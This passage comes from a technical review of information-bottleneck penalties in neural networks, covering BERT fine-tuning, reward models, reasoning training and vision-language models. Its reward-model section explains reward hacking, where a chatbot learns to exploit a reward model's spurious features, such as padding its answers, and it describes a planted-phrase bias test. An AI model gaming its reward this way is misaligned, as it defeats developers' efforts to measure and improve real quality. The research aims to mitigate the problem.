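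Information can fall as the clusters tighten or as they loosen. If the noise is fixed and the scatter shrinks, the clusters tighten, as in the noisy tanh networks of Goldfeld and colleagues. They loosen if the noise grows while the scatter stays fixed. A trainable encoder can shrink the scatter and increase the noise at the same time.

The same researchers tested this with CEB, which penalises superfluous information directly. They trained 140 networks, using four combinations of architecture and image dataset, seven penalty strengths and five random seeds. They set the penalty strength by weighting the cross-entropy from 2 to 1,000, which corresponds to a β from about 0.33 down to 0.001 in the convention used here.

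On test data, I(X;Z|Y) had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the looseness of the clusters, so networks with less superfluous information tended to have looser clusters. This would be expected if CEB lowers information mainly by adding noise. I(X;Z|Y) also had a correlation of 0.74 with test accuracy and about 0.3 with the generalisation gap, so more compressed networks tended to have lower accuracy and a somewhat smaller gap. These results again depend on the range of β, because the strongest penalties left the networks underfitted.

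A second set of experiments kept the noise fixed and changed the clustering. The noise was Gaussian dropout, which multiplies a unit's output by a random factor centred on 1. As mentioned earlier, I(X;Z) is finite with this kind of noise. This isn't obvious, because the noise is proportional to the output and so nearly vanishes when the output is close to zero. If that happened for enough inputs, the information could be infinite.

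The proof requires the inputs to have a bounded density on a bounded, connected region and the activation function to be analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point, as tanh and the sigmoid do. The main step shows that the average of log |f(X)| is finite, where f(X) is the output before the noise. Because f is analytic, near a point where it is zero |f| shrinks no faster than some power q of the distance r to the nearest zero, so log |f| is no lower than about q log r. Although log r falls without limit as r approaches zero, its integral is finite (the integral of ln r from 0 to 1 is −1). Outputs very close to zero are therefore too rare to make the information infinite.

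In the dropout experiments, an extra term in the loss rewarded tight clusters in some networks and discouraged them in others. The experimenters trained three kinds of image classifier and a small language model that sorts news articles by topic. They estimated I(X;Z) instead of I(X;Z|Y) because each class had too few examples, but the estimates were so much larger than the label's entropy that both quantities would rank the networks almost identically. On the training data, information correlated at −0.46 with the looseness of the clusters. Neither measure predicted training accuracy well (the correlations were −0.17 for information and −0.05 for looseness), and networks could fit well with tight or loose clusters.

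The correlation between information and clustering also varied in sign across three groups of dropout networks. One group was trained on CIFAR-100, and the other two used an image network called VGG11 with different settings of the clustering term. Their correlations were −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. One group underfitted, one overfitted and one did neither, and the researchers suggest that how well a network generalises may influence both measures. That is plausible, but the CIFAR-100 group also differed from the other two in dataset and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fit.

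### Separating cause from correlation

None of these studies changes I(X;Z) while holding everything else fixed. The constrained networks of Kawaguchi and colleagues come closest, but they all had the same target of 1.5 nats. Using several targets would turn their method into a test of cause and effect:

1. Fix the architecture, the training set, the optimiser and the weight decay, and use a noisy encoder so that I(X;Z) is finite.
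2. Choose several targets for I(X;Z), from just above the label's entropy up to the level that an unconstrained network reaches. Assign training runs to the targets at random, and let the program adjust β to hold each one.
3. Train every run to the same training loss, so that an underfitted network cannot pass for a compressed one.
4. Reach each target in two ways, by adding noise to the representations and by tightening the clusters while the noise stays fixed.
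5. Compare accuracy on new data, with many random seeds for each target.

If accuracy depended on the target I(X;Z) but not on whether the network reached it through noise or clustering, that would be good evidence that the amount of information matters. If the two methods gave different accuracies at the same I(X;Z), the benefit would come from the noise or the geometry of the representation, as Amjad and Geiger suspect it does in VIB.

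In the third step, some runs at low targets may never reach the required training loss, and dropping them would leave only networks that happened to cope well with compression. The experimenter should therefore also report the accuracy of all runs after equal training time. Matching the training loss also hides any benefit that comes from fitting the training set less closely, which is how many regularisers work.

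An engineer who only wants to know whether to add the penalty can rely on the simpler comparison with β = 0 in the same noisy network, provided they tune dropout and weight decay equally thoroughly for both versions.

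## Adding the penalty when fine-tuning pretrained language models

A compression penalty can make a fine-tuned language model more accurate when there are only a few hundred labelled examples, but most of the gain disappears by a few thousand. In tests on BERT, more than half of the gain came from an extra layer and remained when the penalty weight β was zero. Evidence from large generative models is mixed, and several methods named after the information bottleneck penalise something else.

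### Why pretrained models are the favourable case

A language model pretrained on a huge amount of text has internal values that record grammar, topic, tone, names and much else. Fine-tuning trains it further on labelled examples of one task. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative, for example, requires the tone but not the names of the actors. As Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argue, many features of a general-purpose model must be irrelevant to any single task, and a small labelled set may not show which ones.

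Suppose a model has 768 irrelevant on/off features, each of which matches a two-way label half the time in the long run. In a sample of 200 examples, the most misleading feature will match or contradict the label about 62% of the time by chance. In a sample of 6,000, it will do so about 52% of the time. A classifier trained on the small sample can easily mistake a chance correlation for a weak but real one.

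The penalty cannot directly separate features that predict the label only by accident from those that are reliably predictive, because both improve predictions on the training set. Keeping either kind adds to the loss, and whether this is enough to remove the misleading features depends on β.

### Where the bottleneck sits

VIBERT, a method by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, adds a variational bottleneck to BERT. BERT turns a text into 768 numbers. A small network maps these to a mean and standard deviation for each of K bottleneck dimensions, and the classifier receives only values sampled from these distributions. This adds about 1.2% to the number of weights and 4% to the training time.

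Training updates all of BERT's weights, so the bound for frozen encoders does not apply. The penalty constrains only the bottleneck's output, so BERT's 768-dimensional output can stay as detailed as before if the small network discards the detail. If BERT were frozen, the small network would have to do all the discarding.

The compression depends on K, which caps the number of dimensions, and β, which sets the penalty for using them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fixed K and varied β on three small tasks. At low β, the validation loss was well above the training loss, a sign of overfitting. The difference shrank as β increased, until both losses rose sharply because too little label information remained. They also increased β in proportion to the number of epochs completed, so the penalty was weakest when the network began fitting the data.

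VIBERT used very small values of β, which started between 0.000001 and 0.0001 and reached at most about 0.0025. The exact objective keeps a feature if its information about the label, divided by its information about the input, exceeds β. The misleading feature that matches 62% of labels appears to carry 0.04 bits about the label for 1 bit about the input, so the exact objective would keep it at every β that VIBERT used. If VIBERT suppresses such features, the cause must be the noise, the loose bound or the narrow layer.

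### How much of VIBERT's gain comes from the penalty

VIBERT dates from 2021 and was built on BERT models with 110 million and 340 million parameters, both small by current standards. The experiments compared it with plain BERT and with three other regularisers, namely dropout, weight decay towards the pretrained weights, and mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training. The table gives average test scores over three runs of the smaller model. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and there are about 2,500 training examples. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

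| Method | RTE | STS-B | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 84.9 | 1 |
| Dropout | 65.8 | 84.3 | 4 |
| Mixout | 67.7 | 85.2 | 9 |
| Weight decay | 68.6 | 85.0 | 7 |
| VIBERT with β = 0 | 69.6 | 87.1 | 4 |
| VIBERT | 70.5 | 87.6 | 12 |

With β = 0, the loss has no term that favours noise, so the bottleneck becomes an ordinary narrow layer. That layer alone produced 1.7 of the 2.6 points gained on RTE, 2.2 of the 2.7 gained on STS-B, and about half the gain on a third task, recognising paraphrases. The penalty added the remaining 0.9 points on RTE, which is only slightly more than the standard error of the difference between two averages of three runs.

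The experimenters also searched over three times as many settings for VIBERT as for the version with β = 0, and more than for any rival. They chose settings using validation data, so the wider search doesn't directly inflate the test scores, but it is more likely to find settings that suit the task.

In a larger test over 50 random seeds, VIBERT did consistently better than plain BERT on all three tasks, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to lucky seeds. Because the test did not include the version with β = 0, it doesn't show what the penalty contributed.

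With the 340-million-parameter BERT, VIBERT again gained 2.7 points on RTE, but mixout gained 1.4, so VIBERT's lead over the best rival halved. On paraphrases, VIBERT beat weight decay by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

### More labelled data

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained on samples of different sizes from four large datasets. In SNLI and MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. IMDB and Yelp contain reviews. The table shows VIBERT's gain over plain BERT in percentage points.

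| Training examples | SNLI | MNLI | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6,000 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

With 200 training examples, VIBERT beat the best alternative on every dataset, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. With 6,000, it was still ahead on MNLI, but dropout beat it on the other three datasets by 0.2 to 1 point. Even 6,000 examples are about 1% of SNLI. These experiments tried 22 settings for VIBERT but nine or fewer for each alternative, and they didn't test a version with β = 0, so it is unknown how much of these gains came from the layer.

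The benefit shrinks with more data, as expected of any useful regulariser, because accidental patterns are rarer in a larger sample. The persistent gain on MNLI is harder to explain this way.

### Gains on other inference datasets

The same models, trained on 6,000 examples, improved much more on 15 inference test sets. Of these, 13 came from other sources than the training data for the models trained on SNLI, and 11 did for those trained on MNLI.

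| Trained on | Sets that improved | Range of gains | Median change | Average change | Worst change | Average change with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 13 of 15 | 1.3 to 15.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| MNLI | 13 of 15 | 0.5 to 16.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | −4.8 | 0.9 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Sentence pairs in these datasets contain superficial clues to the label, such as particular words in the second sentence. If a few deeper features predict the label as well as many superficial ones, a penalty on information should favour the deeper ones.

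To test this, they froze each trained encoder and taught a new classifier to guess the label from the second sentence alone, which should be impossible without superficial clues. On SNLI's development set, the classifier reached 54% with BERT's representations and 37% with VIBERT's, where chance is about 33%. But the new classifier received noisy samples from VIBERT, while VIBERT's own classifier uses the noise-free mean at test time, so noise may have hidden some clues that were still present.

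The experimenters chose settings separately for each target dataset using labelled examples from its development set, so the gains are larger than an engineer could expect on data with no labels for tuning. VIBERT had 22 settings to choose from, weight decay had seven, and plain BERT had no comparable settings to adjust.

### Tighter estimates of the same penalty

If VIBERT works by lowering I(X;Z), a better estimate of I(X;Z) should help more. Pichler and colleagues tested this in the same setup with their estimator, KNIFE. It uses the identity

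I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|X)

where h is entropy for continuous variables. The encoder adds Gaussian noise of known size, so h(Z|X) has an exact formula. KNIFE estimates only h(Z), using its adaptive mixture of Gaussians where VIBERT has a fixed prior. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Estimate of I(X;Z) | RTE | STS-B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 69.4 | 89.2 |
| VIBERT's upper bound | 70.9 | 90.0 |
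| CLUB, another upper bound | 70.7 | 89.7 |
| KNIFE | 72.3 | 90.3 |
| InfoNCE, a lower bound | 70.6 | 89.4 |
| NWJ, a lower bound | 69.6 | 89.8 |
| MINE, a lower bound | 69.0 | 88.0 |

Minimising a lower bound on mutual information does not necessarily reduce the mutual information itself, which may be why MINE did worse than no penalty. KNIFE's top score is consistent with the idea that a tighter upper bound makes a better regulariser. But the scores come from validation sets, and RTE's validation set is much smaller than its test set. The comparison also lacks a version with β = 0. In the original VIBERT experiments, the extra layer alone gained 1.7 points on RTE, more than the 1.5 points VIBERT gained in this comparison.

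### Reward models

Since 2024, researchers have used the bottleneck with generative models mainly to train reward models. To train a chatbot, developers often collect people's choices between pairs of responses, train a reward model to score the preferred response higher, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. If the reward model has learned that longer answers are better, the chatbot learns to pad its answers, and the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. An irrelevant feature does more damage here than in a classifier because reinforcement learning searches for responses that exploit it.

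*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a VIB layer between the language model that reads a response and the small network that scores it. Its stated objective penalises the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y), as in CEB, but its training loss sums the divergence from a standard normal prior over the two responses being compared, which bounds I(X;Z). InfoRM therefore also penalises information about which response people prefer. It worked best with 128 dimensions and β = 0.1, a thousand times VIBERT's largest starting value.

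To observe over-optimisation directly, the InfoRM experiments used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the larger model's score eventually fell while the smaller model's score rose. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

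They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of rivals. On requests for help, the InfoRM chatbot won 54.5% of comparisons with a chatbot trained using an ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the chatbot's word probabilities close to their starting values. Against an ordinary reward model with this penalty, InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. It won 41.1% and lost 25.5% against WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. The rivals had tuned learning rates and penalties, but they lacked InfoRM's extra layer and noise, so these results do not isolate the effect of compression.

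A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), used four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and reports how often each reward model picked the preferred response. InfoRM was better in all 16 comparisons on benchmarks from outside the training data, by 2.0 points on average. On data like the training data, the average difference was 0.3 points, and InfoRM was slightly worse with two of the four models. With 6,000 examples, VIBERT also gained little on familiar data and more elsewhere.

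InfoRM on its own did not always beat the ordinary reward model with the closeness penalty. On prompts that test harmlessness, it won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% with Qwen2.5 as the base model, and won 25.1% and lost 27.3% with Llama 3.

### An outside test of InfoRM

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared InfoRM with their own method, CausalRM, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They used 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and ran InfoRM at its recommended β and width. All figures are percentages, and "other tests" means benchmarks from outside the training data.

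| Test | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better solution, maths | 67.9 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Same, other maths tests | 83.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Picks the preferred response, dialogue | 70.6 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Same, other dialogue tests | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers after reinforcement learning, maths | 67.8 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
| Same, other maths tests | 83.1 | 49.9 | 89.6 |

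InfoRM's advantage on unfamiliar data did not reappear. In mathematics, reinforcement learning with InfoRM reduced the language model's accuracy on the main test questions from 66.9% to 48.0%. The reward InfoRM predicted diverged sharply from the share of correct answers, which is the failure it was meant to prevent.

One possible reason is that Miao and colleagues had chosen β and the width using dialogue data. A correct solution and a wrong one may differ in a single digit, and strong compression could blur that difference. If so, a smaller β might have helped, and the result is more evidence against reusing the dialogue settings than against the method itself.

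InfoRM did better in a test with a planted clue. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses in the training data and 20% of rejected ones. At test time, they added it to 30% of each. Accuracy on dialogue fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, by 4.0 for InfoRM and by 1.7 for CausalRM.

This resistance does not follow from the exact bottleneck objective. Recording which responses contain the phrase provides about 0.46 bits of information about the preference and retains at most 2 bits about the pair. The ratio is at least 0.23, well above InfoRM's β of 0.1, so optimising the exact objective would preserve information about the phrase. InfoRM's noise or prior may have weakened the reward model's dependence on it.

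CausalRM also has a compression penalty, but it splits the representation in two and computes the reward from only one part. A second scoring network is trained to predict preferences from the other part, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. Another training term favours reconstructing the language model's original values from both parts together, so the method aims to separate irrelevant information instead of discarding it.

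### Methods that penalise something else

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, argue that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias, because the objective does not constrain that bias. Their method, DIR, is inspired by the bottleneck but penalises only information about a named attribute, such as which response is longer. A second network learns to predict the attribute from the reward model's internal values, and the reward model learns to make this prediction uninformative. DIR can therefore target a clue that predicts the training labels, but only if the designer has thought of it.

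The 2025 version of InfoRM adds "information bottleneck latent" regularisation, which acts on the chatbot rather than the reward model. It penalises responses whose InfoRM representations lie far from those of the chatbot's responses before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses tend to be such outliers. With this addition, the system beat the ordinary reward model combined with the closeness penalty on the harmlessness prompts where InfoRM alone had lost. The extra term helps by limiting how far the chatbot drifts and does not measure I(X;Z).

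"Bottleneck" has another meaning in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of new ones. The new weights are often in adapters, which pass a layer's values through a narrow inner layer. This narrow layer limits how many weights can depend on the training set, which is closer to restricting encoder complexity. It does not limit I(X;Z), because a direct connection carries the original values around the adapter.

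### Reasoning training

Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, apply the name to models that write out their reasoning before answering. If q is the question, r the written reasoning and a the correct answer, they start from

I(q;r) − β I(r;a)

with β on the answer term. The reasoning should say little about the question and much about the answer. They assume that the overall entropy of the reasoning, H(r), stays constant in training, and replace the objective with an upper bound:

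β H(r|q,a) − H(r|q)

Computing H(r|q,a) would require generating extra text with the answer supplied. They avoid this by setting β = 2 (0.5 in the convention used here) and substituting a quantity that reinforcement learning already provides. The term they finally add to the training objective, which the program maximises, is a multiple of

Σₜ Aₜ Hₜ

where Hₜ is the model's uncertainty about the next token and Aₜ, the advantage, measures how much better than expected the chosen token turned out. The term favours more uncertainty at successful tokens and less at unsuccessful ones. It contains no estimate of mutual information.

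The link to the original objective is also weak. To prove a generalisation bound, Lei and colleagues use the fact that the model writes its reasoning without seeing the answer, which makes H(r|q,a) equal to H(r|q). With β = 2, the upper bound then reduces to H(r|q), and minimising it would make the reasoning more predictable everywhere. The weighting by advantage comes from the later substitution, not from the bottleneck.

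They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,000 mathematics questions with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DAPO, and averaged accuracy over three competition exams.

| Added term | PPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 40.6 |
| Plain token entropy | 29.5 | 38.1 |
| Entropy weighted by advantage | 33.7 | 42.7 |

These are the scores of the best checkpoints on the exams themselves. The exams have only 100 problems in total, and two have 30 each, so reliably solving one more problem on each of those two would raise the average by 2.2 points. With DAPO, the weighted term lowered the score on the third exam from 86.3 to 85.1. The comparison with plain entropy is also unequal, because the plain entropy term had a weight of 0.001 and the weighted term had a weight of 0.005.

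*IIB-LPO* (2026) likewise starts from a trade-off between the question and the answer and arrives at token entropy weighted by advantage. Such terms may help control how widely a model explores, but they are not evidence about whether compression reduces overfitting. Lei and colleagues describe overfitting as "rarely a concern" in this kind of training.

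## Adding the penalty to pretrained vision and vision-language models

Bottleneck penalties have made vision-language models somewhat more robust to altered images and questions, and less likely to describe objects that are not in the picture. Scores on standard tests usually fell only slightly. It is less clear that the models improved because their representations carried less information. In the two main designs, part of the information bypasses the penalty, and most of the studies did not include a version with the same added layer but no penalty (β = 0).

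### Vittle: a bottleneck inside the language model

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. In the usual design, an image encoder turns the picture into a few hundred vectors, a small network called the projector converts them to the format of word vectors, and a language model takes them as input, followed by the question. Developers then train the model on example questions and answers, a step called visual instruction tuning. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a variational bottleneck at this step, in a method called Vittle.

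The main experiments use LLaVA-v1.5, whose language model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The bottleneck is placed after layer 24. The image encoder stays frozen, while the projector, the language model and the bottleneck train together on 665,000 examples.

1. Take the vector z that layer 24 produces for each token.
2. Pass image tokens through one small network and text tokens through another. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension.
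3. Draw a noisy copy z̃ from the resulting Gaussian distribution.
4. Mix the copy with the original, ẑ = (1 − α)z + αz̃, and pass ẑ to the next layer.
5. Add β times the divergence of the copy's distribution from a prior to the usual loss, for image tokens and for text tokens.

During training, α rises from 0 to 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 at inference. Image tokens come before text tokens, and each token in the language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the distribution for image tokens depends only on the image, while the distribution for text tokens depends on both the image and the text.

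Oh and colleagues set β to 0.1 divided by the number of dimensions, or about 0.00002 for 4,096 dimensions. The division turns a sum over dimensions into an average. Their pseudocode also averages over tokens, which further reduces the weight on the total penalty.

Vittle has two versions with different priors. Vittle (F) uses a fixed standard normal prior, as in the original VIB. Vittle (L) learns one mean and variance for image tokens and another for text tokens, and uses them for all examples. The learned prior constrains the noisy copies less than the fixed one.

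### What bypasses the penalty

The penalty is an upper bound on I(X;z̃), the information the noisy copy carries about the input. But the later layers receive ẑ, half of which is the original z, and nothing in the loss limits I(X;z).

Suppose the penalty fell to zero under the fixed prior. The noisy copy would then be pure standard normal noise ε, unrelated to the input, and the later layers would receive

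ẑ = ½z + ½ε

By the earlier formula for Gaussian noise, a Gaussian dimension of z passes on 0.5 bits if its standard deviation is 1 and 3.3 bits if it is 10. The penalty is zero in both cases. The network can enlarge z without increasing the penalty, so the noise does not put a firm limit on the information either.

A gain in robustness therefore doesn't prove that the model's total information, I(X;ẑ), fell, and Oh and colleagues did not measure it. They measured the divergence between the representations of clean and altered inputs, which fell from 0.068 to 0.047 with the fixed prior and to 0.048 with the learned one. The representations became less sensitive to the alterations, but this could happen without any change in I(X;ẑ).

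### Results on 45 datasets

The evaluation covers 31 sets of open-ended questions, ten tests for hallucinated objects and four general benchmarks. One of the open-ended sets is LB-COCO, which has 90 questions about everyday photographs. The other 30 each represent a kind of shift, and consist of 27 altered versions of LB-COCO and three sets of unusual questions from real users. Nine alterations affect the image (blur, fog and noise, for example), nine affect the text (typos, missing words, or translation into Arabic, Greek or Hindi), and nine affect both. GPT-4o scored the open-ended answers relative to reference answers. The hallucination tests use POPE, in which the task is to identify whether a given object is in the picture.

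| Test | Standard training | Vittle (F) | Vittle (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LB-COCO, unaltered | 77.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| LB-COCO, image altered | 73.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| LB-COCO, text altered | 72.2 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| LB-COCO, both altered | 62.3 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| POPE, unaltered | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.7 |
| POPE, image altered | 84.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| Unusual questions, 60 examples | 51.6 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
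| Unusual questions, 128 examples | 156.9 | 166.1 | 168.8 |
| Unusual questions, 500 examples | 60.0 | 59.7 | 60.4 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 50.9 | 50.9 | 51.1 |

On LB-COCO, the fixed prior raised scores by 0.8 to 2.1 points on altered inputs and lowered them by 1.7 on unaltered ones. The learned prior produced smaller gains and losses. All 28 versions use the same 90 questions, so averaging across them does not remove the chance effects of such a small set. The learned prior did better on unusual questions, but the change was smallest on the largest set. Average scores on the general benchmarks hardly changed, although the fixed prior lowered the score on MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge, from 35.6 to 34.5.

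The size of the gain also depends on the model. In a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, Vittle raised scores by 0.1 to 1.0 points on altered versions of LB-COCO and lowered them by at most 0.3 on the original. In Prism, a 7-billion-parameter model with two image encoders, the fixed prior raised scores by 0.9 points with altered images, 3.5 with altered text and 9.4 with both, and lowered them by 0.4 on unaltered inputs.

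Oh and colleagues also compared Vittle with other training methods. Weight decay scored 73.0 on altered text, the same as the learned prior, but it did worse than standard training on altered images and on inputs with both alterations. ROSS does the opposite of a bottleneck by training the model to reconstruct the image from its internal values. It did worse than standard training on all three kinds of altered LB-COCO, which favours discarding information over keeping more of it. But on POPE, ROSS scored 87.8 on unaltered images and 84.7 on altered ones, almost the same as Vittle. Vittle's gain on POPE is therefore weak evidence that compression helps, since encouraging the model to keep more visual information helps about as much.

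### How much of the bottleneck the model can tolerate

The share of the noisy copy in the mixture, α, affects the results as follows. The scores are for the learned prior.

| Final α | LB-COCO, unaltered | LB-COCO, text altered | POPE, unaltered | POPE, image altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 87.2 | 84.2 |
| 0.25 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 87.3 | 84.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.7 | 73.0 | 87.7 | 84.9 |
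| 0.75 or 1 | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |

A share of 0.1 produced the full gain on altered text without reducing performance on unaltered questions. A larger share improved results only on POPE.

When α was 0.75 or 1, the language-modelling loss diverged late in training. Oh and colleagues suspect that the model cannot produce valid answers from the penalised representation alone. If so, a full bottleneck harms fit too much, and the method works only because the original representation bypasses the bottleneck. Optimisation could also be the problem, because the bottleneck's networks are new and, at α = 1, their output replaces the vectors in the middle of a working pretrained model. A run with α = 1 and β = 0 would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the penalty but keep the new networks.

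Oh and colleagues tried placing the bottleneck at layers 8, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31, but training did not converge with it in the early layers, so they report results only for the last three. Layer 24 was best on POPE and layer 28 on LB-COCO, and both did better than layer 31. They also tried five values of β, from a tenth of the default to ten times it. Stronger penalties helped on POPE but not on LB-COCO. They chose the layer and β using only unaltered data, so the choice did not favour Vittle on the altered tests.

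None of the five values was zero, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra networks and the noise. This is a serious gap because an extra layer alone produced more than half of VIBERT's gain on BERT. The overhead is modest, at 1.5% more parameters, about 20% more training time and about 2% more time per answer.

### A bottleneck on the projector alone

The projector is a natural place for a bottleneck because everything the language model receives about the image passes through it. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, freeze the image encoder and the language model and train only the projector, on 5,000 image-text pairs. Their method, AdaVIB, gives each image token a mean and a noise level, and does not mix the result with an unpenalised original. The layer that computes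 the mean starts from the pretrained projector's weights, which may be why this full bottleneck trains successfully when Vittle's does not. The penalty is also very weak, with β = 0.0000001.

AdaVIB adjusts β for each example. It compares the average image token with every word vector in the language model and computes the entropy H of the resulting distribution. A low entropy means that the image token closely matches only a few words, which Bai and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. They multiply β by

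−log(H / log V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, so overconfident examples get a stronger penalty. In one of the two models they tested, MiniGPT-4, H averaged 0.64 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.30 with AdaVIB. With natural logarithms and a vocabulary of 32,000, these averages give multipliers of 2.8 and 2.1, so the adjustment is fairly mild.

The table shows the percentage of generated captions that mention an object not in the picture.

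| Training | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.1 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the projector | 19.3 | 26.7 |
| Fine-tuning with dropout (better of two placements) | 18.5 | 22.7 |
| AdaVIB without random sampling | 18.5 | 22.3 |
| AdaVIB without the adaptive β | 17.1 | 19.2 |
| AdaVIB | 16.2 | 18.4 |

On LLaVA-1.5, AdaVIB reduced the hallucination rate by 8.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning is close to a β = 0 control, because without the penalty, training would tend to remove the projector's noise, so this comparison supports the penalty better than Vittle's experiments do. Dropout achieved about half of the reduction, and the adaptive β accounts for less than a point of it.

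There is less evidence on loss of fit. Hallucinations became more common when β was much larger, which suggests that the projector was losing useful detail. But the caption scores don't measure how many real objects the captions leave out, and a caption that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. POPE partly addresses this concern, because wrongly answering that an object is absent lowers a model's score. AdaVIB's F1 score on POPE, which combines precision and recall, was 1.2 to 3.4 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

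AdaVIB's penalty also measures information only loosely. According to the paper's formulas, the penalty applies to a distribution computed from the average of the image's vectors, so it doesn't cover details that cancel out in the average. The closed-form expression for the penalty also reverses the order of the two distributions in VIB's divergence, and the reversed version grows much faster as the noise shrinks. With a standard normal prior, a dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.05 would have a penalty of nearly 1,000 nats instead of 4.5. If the experiments used this expression, that would help explain why such a tiny β worked best.

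*VIB-Probe* (2026) also applies a variational bottleneck to hallucinations in vision-language models, with the aim of detecting them as well as reducing them.

### Adapting CLIP with few labels

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's vector with those of the class names. Engineers often improve on this with a handful of labelled images per class. In prompt learning, they freeze both encoders and train only a few vectors placed before each class name. Even training so few vectors can lead to overfitting. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) describes how it can pull the text representations away from what CLIP originally learned, which is why researchers also test on classes absent from the training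 set. Most of this work uses 16 images per class, and *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (2025) notes that few studies try one, two or four.

An information penalty might help most with so few labels, but there is little direct evidence. The closest method is CIBR, from Ji, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *CIBR*, which adds this penalty to CLIP's usual loss:

λ [ I(Zᵥ;Xᵥ|Xₜ) + I(Zₜ;Xₜ|Xᵥ) ]

Here Xᵥ is the image, Xₜ is the caption, and Zᵥ and Zₜ are their representations. The penalty applies to the superfluous information in each representation, using the paired input instead of the label to determine what is superfluous. For a photograph with the caption "a dog on a beach", the first term might penalise information about the lighting, and the second might penalise information about the caption's exact wording.

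Ji and colleagues tested classification without labelled examples from the target datasets. CIBR was more accurate than CLIP on all seven datasets, by 1.9 to 5.6 points, and than MaPLe, a prompt-learning method, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. It also ranked the right image first for 63.4% of MSCOCO captions, compared with 58.6% for CLIP. ImageNet accuracy peaked at about λ = 0.5 and fell slightly at higher values.

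These results need caution. The paper gives few training details, so it is hard to separate the effect of the penalty from that of further training. The baseline is also puzzling. Ji and colleagues report 72.3% for CLIP on DTD (textures) and 63.1% on EuroSAT (satellite images). *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports only 44.4% and 42.2% for CLIP without training examples, using an image encoder that divides pictures into smaller patches. These differences are much larger than CIBR's gains and suggest that the two evaluations were not comparable. CIBR also estimates information with MINE, the lower bound that did worse than no penalty in the tests on BERT.

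*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) offers indirect support for the idea behind CIBR. It suggests that a small text encoder acts as an implicit bottleneck, while a larger one can also encode odd phrasing and noise in web captions. The paper reports overfitting consistent with this explanation, but did not test it with an information penalty. Failures with few labels also have rival explanations. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* attributes them to the Adam optimiser, which would make changing the optimiser a more direct remedy than adding a penalty.

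Adding noise without an information penalty has had mixed results. *Multiple Stochastic Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Adaptation under Extreme Domain Shift* (2025) compares fixed prompts with prompts sampled from a distribution. With one labelled image per class, one sampling method raised accuracy on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images, from 27.5% to 30.7% and left accuracy on EuroSAT almost unchanged. Another lowered accuracy to 22.7% on ISIC and 67.4% on EuroSAT.

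### Substitutes for mutual information in frozen image encoders

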